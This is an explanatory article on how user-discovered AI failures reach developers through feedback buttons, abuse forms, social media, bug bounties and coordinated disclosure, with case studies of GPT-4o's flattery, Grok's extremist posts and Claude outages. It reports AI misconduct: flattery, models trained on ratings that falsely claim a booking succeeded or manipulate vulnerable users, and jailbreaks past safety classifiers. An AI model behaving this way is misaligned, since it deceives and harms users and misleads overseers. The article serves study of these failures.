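# How user-discovered AI failures reach developers: feedback buttons, abuse reports, social media, bug bounties and disclosure

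## What channels carry user-found AI failures to developers?

An AI failure is behaviour of a deployed AI system that its developer did not intend or would want to correct, from a wrong tone to help with a crime. Developers test their systems before release, but some failures appear only when the public uses the systems for purposes that no tester had in mind. Developers can learn of these failures when a customer presses a feedback button under an answer, a victim fills in a report form, someone posts a screenshot or a researcher sends a private report.

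In late April 2025, for instance, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and ChatGPT began to flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Checks before release had generally looked good, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was also hard to notice after release, because the chatbot still answered every question without crashing, and people who are told their plan is brilliant have little reason to complain.

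The people harmed by an AI failure are often the best placed to notice it. According to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026), users can discover harms specific to their own community that researchers and practitioners had overlooked. Some of the people harmed never used the product. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which catalogues AI harms from 18 months of Reddit posts, some people describe becoming targets of "revenge porn" after a widely used AI tool let others undress them in photos. Medicine and aviation have long had systems for collecting individual reports, on suspected vaccine side effects and on flight safety, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a system for AI inspired by both.

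### Why a model failure is not an ordinary bug

Software companies have handled bug reports for decades, and AI developers borrowed many of their methods. These methods fit language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots, rather badly.

One problem with user reports is that a failure may not recur, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice of each token as a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token and give the same answer every time. But in the tests in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an identical prompt at temperature zero still gave distinct outputs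 in roughly 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and in about 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Both models are old by now, and answers that differ in wording may still reach the same conclusion. But if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question one time in twenty, an employee who tries the reported question five times has a 77% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Some recipients set a threshold for how often a failure must recur. The public safety programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts reports of planted text hijacking an AI agent only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time.

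Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, but an engineer can usually trace them to specific lines of code and correct those. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can identify the ones that make it flatter users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the GPT-4o update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the flattery. A repair therefore means going back to an earlier version, rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, training it further, or putting a filter around it. Afterwards the developer can't confirm the fix by reading code, so it has to test the model many times and count how often the failure recurs.

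People may also disagree about whether anything failed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the flattery episode, OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, acknowledge in *FLARE-AI* that any definition of a reportable flaw rests on choices about what behaviour is acceptable. Developers sometimes change their minds about what counts as a failure. In June 2026 Anthropic had its new Claude Fable 5 give less effective help, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models. This was policy, so Anthropic did not consider it a failure at release. After what the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called a huge outcry, the company apologised and made the restriction visible.

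### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Models flatter people who never asked for it, but a jailbreak is a failure that users cause on purpose, by prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests.

Sources differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the word for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses it for added text that works on many different requests, even in unrelated fields. It proposes that officials grade breadth in three steps: a single prompt, many prompts in one field, and many prompts across several fields. A technique that unblocked every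 kind of cyberattack request and nothing else would be universal by Anthropic's wording but would only reach the middle step of the CNAS scale.

Much of the defence against jailbreaks comes from safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Because a classifier is separate, a developer can retrain it in response to a jailbreak report without changing the main model. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and sometimes block harmless content, and the developer decides which mistake to prefer. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin gives an attacker little of value, but the margin also means that a programmer with an innocent debugging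 question may be refused.

So a single setting produces two opposite kinds of reports, about dangerous requests that got through and about harmless requests that were refused. Anthropic intended some harmless requests to be refused but still wants fewer of these refusals, so they only just meet the definition of a failure.

How to rate severity is also unsettled. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe it in objective terms. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, had proposed a rating scale modelled on the one used for software security flaws.

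### The path of a report

Between a user's first suspicion and a repaired system lie six steps.

1. Notice. Someone has to see that the behaviour is wrong. An insult is easy to spot and a confident falsehood is not. If a model gives worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect, each of them sees only their own answer and has nothing to compare it with.
2. Report. That person has to find a way to tell the developer and think it worth the trouble. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, asked eBay users to report imaginary problems with the site's AI tools. Some of those with a serious harm to report passed over the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, which they took for a mere vote, and searched the menus for something else. Others saw the point of giving feedback but doubted that anyone would read it.
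3. Route. The message has to get to a team that deals with problems of its kind. Developers often have two or three separate email addresses for different sorts of report, according to Longpre and colleagues, and outsiders mix them up.
4. Triage. Staff sort the incoming reports by whether they are real, new and serious, and pass them to the people who own the problem. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
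5. Reproduce. An engineer has to make the system fail again. For that, developers told Longpre and colleagues, they need the model, its version, the way the user reached it (website, programming interface, another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.
6. Fix. The developer changes something and checks that the change holds. It may do damage of its own: when Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

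Real cases don't always follow this order. Triage staff may need to reproduce a failure before they can tell how serious it is, and an emergency can require a stopgap before anyone understands the cause.

### Reach, noise and delay

A channel can go wrong by losing reports, by burying good ones under bad ones, or by being slow.

Reach is the share of user-noticed failures that get to a team able to act on them. It depends on the steps from reporting to triage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people who notice a failure report it, half of those reports get to the right inbox, and triage passes on half of what it receives. Each person who notices the failure then has a 2.5% chance of getting word to someone who can act. A failure that ten people notice gets through about 22% of the time, and one that a thousand people notice almost surely does. With these numbers, the channels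 favour common failures, and a jailbreak known to only one person has a 2.5% chance of getting through.

The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that reports go missing independently, and often they won't. Frik and colleagues found that the preset categories on feedback forms always covered the quality of the answer but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. If a form has no category for bias, many complaints about bias can be lost for the same reason.

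Noise means reports that are mistaken, duplicate, trivial or impossible to reproduce. They take up staff time needed for real failures. But some reports that look like noise are useful. Although a tenth report of the same jailbreak wastes time, thousands of complaints about flattery are good evidence of how widespread it is. A report that nobody could reproduce may also describe a real failure that occurs one time in twenty.

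Developers can cut noise by asking for more detail, but fewer people will then report. The reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In their consultations with 49 experts, people who file reports wanted simple forms, while people who receive them wanted complete reports.

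Delay is the time between a user noticing a failure and the developer learning of it, plus the time the developer then takes to fix it. The first part depends mostly on the channel, and the second on the kind of repair and how urgent the developer thinks it is. Delay does not include the time before anyone notices the failure.

### The five channels

In-product feedback covers users' ratings, comments and bug reports. Abuse reports go through forms for illegal or harmful content. Social media is a channel only if the developer's staff read it. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws within its published scope, which often excludes jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw privately and publishing only after an agreed time or a fix. In software security, an intermediary often helps with this. For example, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon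 University has taken in reports and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988.

Longpre and colleagues distinguish flaws from incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to breach a policy, and an incident is an event that has already done harm or broken a rule. Abuse reports mostly concern incidents, while bounties and coordinated disclosure mostly concern flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Feedback buttons and social media carry reports of both, along with many complaints about matters of taste.

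What reporters get back varies the most. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages AI safety research, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, have reported jailbreaks to developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what they got in return. The table includes several of their experiences.

| Channel | Who uses it | What the developer receives | Who reads it | What the reporter gets back |
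|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-product feedback | Any user, on the spot | A thumbs up or down, often with a preset category and a comment | Product teams, largely as totals; the votes may also feed into training | A thank-you message or a tick; Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no receipt for a thumbs-down at Google |
| Abuse reports | People who come across illegal or harmful content, including people whom another user has harmed | A form about particular content and the rule or law it breaks | Usually legal staff or the staff who enforce usage rules | Little certainty: Google's legal form carries a notice that it guarantees no action |
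| Social media | Anyone with an account, including jailbreakers | Public posts and screenshots, often without the full conversation or the model version | Whichever employees happen to see them | Public attention and perhaps an employee's reply |
| Bug bounties | Outsiders with technical skill; some programmes admit only applicants whom the company accepts | A structured account of a flaw within the scope, with evidence | The company's safety or security triage team | A severity grade, money for a valid find, and in many jailbreak programmes a duty of silence |
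| Coordinated disclosure | Researchers, security firms, other AI companies | A private technical report and a plan for publication | Safety or security staff, sometimes through an intermediary | At best a fix, credit and freedom to publish; at SpaceXAI, Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |

Some of the rows overlap. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, but it is in substance coordinated disclosure, because it pays no rewards, requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they and the company agree on timing. A flaw can also affect several developers at once, and researchers who brought such flaws to Longpre and colleagues often learned that they would have to report them through several systems, each with its own form.

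Developers can also learn of failures outside these five channels, through regulators and the press. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act provides a system for reporting incidents to regulators. Journalists noticed GPT-4o's flattery quickly, and Willison (2025) had heard from several of them by 30 April.

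## What do feedback buttons tell a developer?

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each answer. Pressing one takes a second and requires no technical knowledge, so ordinary users are more likely to give feedback this way than through any other channel.

### What a click sends

The developer receives the rating, any category or comment the user adds, and usually the conversation. It also gets wider rights over that conversation than it has over ordinary chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if the user has opted out of having chats used for training.

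Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. An ordinary chat that a user deletes leaves Anthropic's storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*. The same terms apply when business customers rate a conversation, although Anthropic doesn't otherwise train on their data by default. The business version of the training policy lets the owner of a company account switch the rating buttons off. Doing so protects the company's documents but stops its staff from reporting failures this way.

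Google has similar rules for its Gemini chatbot. If a user turns off a setting called Keep Activity, Google keeps new chats for only 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if that user sends feedback, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lets the company collect the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files. Trained reviewers read the material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

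Developers have good reason to want the conversation along with the rating, because a thumbs-down alone gives engineers nothing to reproduce. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that nobody has reported, so a click may also let them read a chat they otherwise couldn't. But people with the most sensitive problems, such as a medical question that the chatbot got badly wrong, have the most reason not to click.

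Developers rarely reply to users' feedback. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account, so a reviewer with a question can't easily ask the person who complained. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 400 had rated an answer, 152 had written a comment, and only 17 appear to have received any follow-up.

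### What developers do with ratings

Developers use feedback buttons partly to find conversations for staff to check for problems. In some products, staff rarely read conversations otherwise. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says that people don't review Gemini's responses there unless the user gives feedback or, rarely, to address abuse or harm.

Developers also count ratings in A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version of the model while another group keeps the old one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on Meta's AI chatbot, where users can attach a heart to an answer. Only about one answer in a thousand got a heart. Three versions of the model each received at least a million prompts, and one new version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, from roughly 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097.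 The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from under 1% to nearly 19%, so the increase was barely large enough to rule out chance. When hearts are this rare, even a test on millions of prompts can miss a change of a few percent.

Third, developers use feedback to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a scoring system gives each one a score called a reward signal, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Users can't rate every practice answer, so the developer first trains a separate model on past ratings to predict which answers users would like. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart.

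### How many people click

Few users press feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns and at least one answer in about 2% of conversations.

Public research chatbots have received feedback more often. Users of *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a Meta system, rated about 7% of the larger version's turns. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reported ratings in 19% of conversations. Much of the gap is probably because people often visit a research demonstration to test it, whereas Google's developers were trying to get work done.

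Users give feedback far more often in the chat itself than through the buttons. A user who has typed a correction has little reason to press a button too. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each message that followed an answer, and found satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as often as the developers used the buttons. (The model's labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked.) *WildFeedback* (2024) applied a similar method to 148,715 longer chats with OpenAI's models and found such signals in about 12.8% of them. Dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by more than two to one.

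To use these remarks, though, a developer has to run software over conversations that users didn't submit, which raises the privacy problem that voluntary feedback avoids.

### What the ratings are worth

Ratings are informative on average. In a study by BlenderBot 3's developers, paid crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

Praise is less reliable than criticism, and some of it marks a safety failure. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined what people typed in two large public collections of chats. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. In one collection, many of the praised conversations were jailbreak attempts in which users praised the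 model to encourage it to go further.

That study concerned typed praise, but Anthropic has evidence about its own buttons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran an AI classifier on a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated. The classifier flagged those in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that weren't really their own. In some, for example, Claude scripted someone's messages to a romantic partner word for word. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

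The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements, and many of these users expressed regret. But ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer, so the study can't show that users liked the harmful part. But it does show that a developer can't find these false beliefs by looking for thumbs-down ratings.

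Changes in the totals over time are also hard to interpret. Between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially harmful conversations became more common in Anthropic's rated data. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or a different group of people had started rating. They point out that if a model makes fewer simple mistakes, people will send fewer complaints about them, and other conversations will make up a larger share of the data.

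Comments contain more information than votes, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite poor answers using what users said was wrong, and then trained a model on the rewritten answers. The training helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that users' comments do help models improve their answers, but that the usual way of grading the results hides the improvement. They gave models poor answers from real chats to revise, with or without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the comment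 had fixed the problem. For the larger model, the judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because on real chats the system used to judge whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. Agreement was strong in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers, and comments helped there too. In one comparison, an AI judge recognised the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in only 72% of cases where it needed the user's comment. A developer that uses AI to sort feedback should therefore expect it to do worst on the failures that only users can see.

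Even a correct complaint may apply only to the person making it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of the complaints in the real chats they studied would apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the complaint reflects their own preference rather than a fault in the recipe.

### Training a model to be liked

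When a developer uses ratings as a reward signal, the model learns whatever gets good ratings, including behavior that nobody wanted. In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues combined predicted hearts with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them from real users, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The trained model began saying goodbye too early, and in some chats it did so in every message. The predictor also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

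Another Meta team had similar trouble with the company's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to answer at length instead of asking. Users also tend to click at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. In a failed experiment, one version scored very well with Meta's reward model while users' engagement fell. The team then decided against using predicted thumbs as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for choosing training examples.

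Worse, the model may treat different users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

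In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% proper advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

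Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another AI model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip.

The experiments involved no real users, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers wrote the background descriptions so that the 2% seemed gullible, though they report that the result held without that hint. The study therefore shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. If it did happen in one, the ratings would still be high, because the manipulated users would also click thumbs-up.

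### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes using ratings in both training and testing. For each major update to the model, staff typically tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored the model's answers on several reward signals, including whether they were correct, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

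The April update to ChatGPT included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

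Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety checks and an A/B test with a small share of users. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the new model. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although employees had been discussing the risk for a while.

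OpenAI followed the good metrics despite vague unease among its testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), which removed much of the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

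User ratings therefore helped cause the failure and then helped get the model approved for release. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people would rate highly, and the A/B test then checked, among other things, whether people rated its answers highly. A more flattering model would do well on that test whether or not it was a better one. It was the testers, judging by something other than users' approval, who noticed a problem.

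User feedback may also have helped reveal the failure over the weekend, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate button ratings from other complaints, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

It is also unclear how new the practice was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, after collecting thumbs data for a couple of years, seemed to be using it this way for the first time. Yet in its first statement on the episode, OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs ratings as normal practice. Ratings may have played a smaller or different part in earlier updates.

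Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to let its testers' doubts block a release even when the A/B results look good.

### Why rare failures disappear

OpenAI's signals were misleading before the release, but the flattery was common enough to become obvious within days. A rare failure may not show up at all. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers, though the rating rate is in line with the measured ones.

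Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and receives 500,000 negative ratings. Of the people who encounter a failure, half notice it, and 1% of those who notice give the answer a thumbs-down. Staff read a random sample of 5,000 negative ratings a day.

| | Failure in 1 of 100 conversations | Failure in 1 of 1,000,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences a day | 1,000,000 | 100 |
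| Noticed by the user | 500,000 | 50 |
| Negative ratings | 5,000 a day | 1 every two days |
| Share of all negative ratings | about 1% | about 0.0001% |
| Met by staff reading at random | about 50 a day | 1 every 200 days |

The common failure adds 5,000 negative ratings to the usual 500,000. That 1% rise might be mistaken for the effect of a busy day, but it would last, and staff would keep seeing the same complaint. The rare failure doesn't measurably change any total. It would also go undetected in an A/B test, since a million test conversations would contain it about once and have only a 1 in 200 chance of producing a rating for it.

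If staff see an average of one such report every 200 days, there is also a 37% chance that they will see none in any given 200 days. When they do see one, they have only a single odd conversation to go on. That may be enough if it shows detailed help with a weapon, but a subtler failure may look like a fluke.

Persuading more people to click wouldn't solve this. If ten times as many users rated answers, five of the five million negative ratings a day would be useful, and staff reading 5,000 a day at random would still find one about every 200 days.

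Sorting the complaints would help. If software could pick out the 5,000 most alarming and always included the useful one, staff would see it within two days of its arrival. This only works if the user chose the right category or wrote a comment, or if the software can recognise the danger in the conversation itself. Some developers monitor traffic automatically for such danger, which doesn't require users to click a feedback button.

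The calculation's assumption that half of the affected users notice the failure and want it fixed is also generous. With some of the most severe failures, hardly any do. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has what they wanted, and if they rate the answer at all, they will probably give it a thumbs-up.

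## How do developers learn of failures from social media?

A thumbs-down on a rare failure will probably go unread, but if enough users find a screenshot of the same failure striking and share it, someone at the company may see it. The developer then usually gets a picture and an opinion, without the record of the conversation that a feedback button sends.

### From a post to an engineer

Whether a post reaches developers depends largely on which employees read X, Reddit, Discord and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and publicly report problems with it. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who had done contract work for Anthropic, claimed on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, answered the next day, according to Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026).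 Arbus denied that Anthropic degrades answers about AI research while the model is in use, but said the company had limited some of its newest model's research skills in training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, Arbus also asked for details and invited Schirano to call, and the two continued the conversation in private. A user without Schirano's connections would probably have waited longer for an answer.

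Developers typically move these complaints into private channels, because engineers can do little with a public post alone. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one responder asks the person complaining to reproduce the fault in a new chat, copy the session's ID, describe the problem through the product's feedback command, open a support request containing the ID, and post the request's number in the thread. The responder explains that staff can't take those details in public. The complaint therefore still has to go through in-product feedback, and if the user gives up partway, it remains only a forum post. One user later returned to the thread and couldn't tell whether the issue had been fixed.

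In the investigations OpenAI and Anthropic have published, people notice the complaints on social media, and neither company mentions software that gathers them from X or Reddit. The tools they describe are for examining complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how, in autumn 2025, OpenAI looked into claims that Codex, its coding agent, had deteriorated. The team rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware it ran on, and was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day. This process starts only once a user has sent feedback.

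In an early example, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Within days they were posting conversations on social media in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and scolded people who corrected it. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a long chat in which it said it loved him. Microsoft wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and two days later it capped them at five turns. The ratings Microsoft collected from users had shown little sign of these problems, with 71% of them thumbs-up in the first week, according to the company.

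### Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025, public complaints got a response about as quickly as they can. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, had started posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI had updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

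By six in the evening on 8 July, xAI had announced that it was removing the Grok posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited "the millions of users on X". Its apology a few days later again thanked X users whose feedback had helped identify the abuse. Both statements are xAI's own account, and they don't distinguish users from journalists or from employees who could see the posts themselves.

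The failure was also unusually easy to check. Grok answers people publicly on X, which xAI owned, so the company could see the reply, its time and the post that had prompted it. It didn't have to rely on a screenshot or open a customer's private chat.

Even so, xAI could learn from the posts only that something was wrong. On 9 July Musk blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later said, in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the update had revived old code which made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The underlying language model hadn't changed. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the bot's new standing instructions.

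### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Claude's conversations are private, and its failures that summer were much less dramatic than Grok's. Anthropic took about a month to fix the first of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's account of the failures.

On 5 August Anthropic mistakenly began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, then one of its main models, to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

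Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors.

The other fault was in how the software chose each next token. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most likely candidates, and a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made it drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had masked this bug until engineers removed it on 26 August, believing they had fixed its cause. Whether the bug appeared could depend on what the chip had computed just before, or on whether someone had switched on debugging tools, and a prompt that failed once might work the next time.

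Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change. But Anthropic had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent system changes, and staff didn't immediately suspect a routine adjustment. The first fixes came between 2 and 4 September, within a week of the spike but 30 days after the misrouting began. The last repairs were due to finish on 18 September.

The complaints were hard to connect partly because users could give contradictory but accurate reports, depending on how they reached the model. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Among customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of requests, and through Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%.

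The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. A few people therefore had repeated failures while most noticed nothing. Still, even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many people. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. With sticky routing the real chance is lower, but the people affected have a worse experience.

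"The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting," Anthropic wrote in a passage that Willison quoted, explaining that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Engineers would normally have examined the failed conversations, but the company's privacy controls often kept them from opening a conversation that a user had described on Reddit without pressing the feedback button.

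Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports" that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

Afterwards Anthropic developed tests that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, said it would continuously test the systems that serve customers, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised tools for investigating public complaints without weakening users' privacy. In a comment that appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that software companies run on each piece of code, and by the decision to rely even more on evaluations instead.

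### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about a similar series of complaints. This time the faults were in the coding product around the model, and three changes again overlapped.

The earliest of them began with user feedback. In February people had complained that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium. In its tests, medium had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the new default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

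On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its actions. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in this, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

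In early March, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude had become worse. At first it struggled to tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. It later credited people who had used the feedback command or had posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

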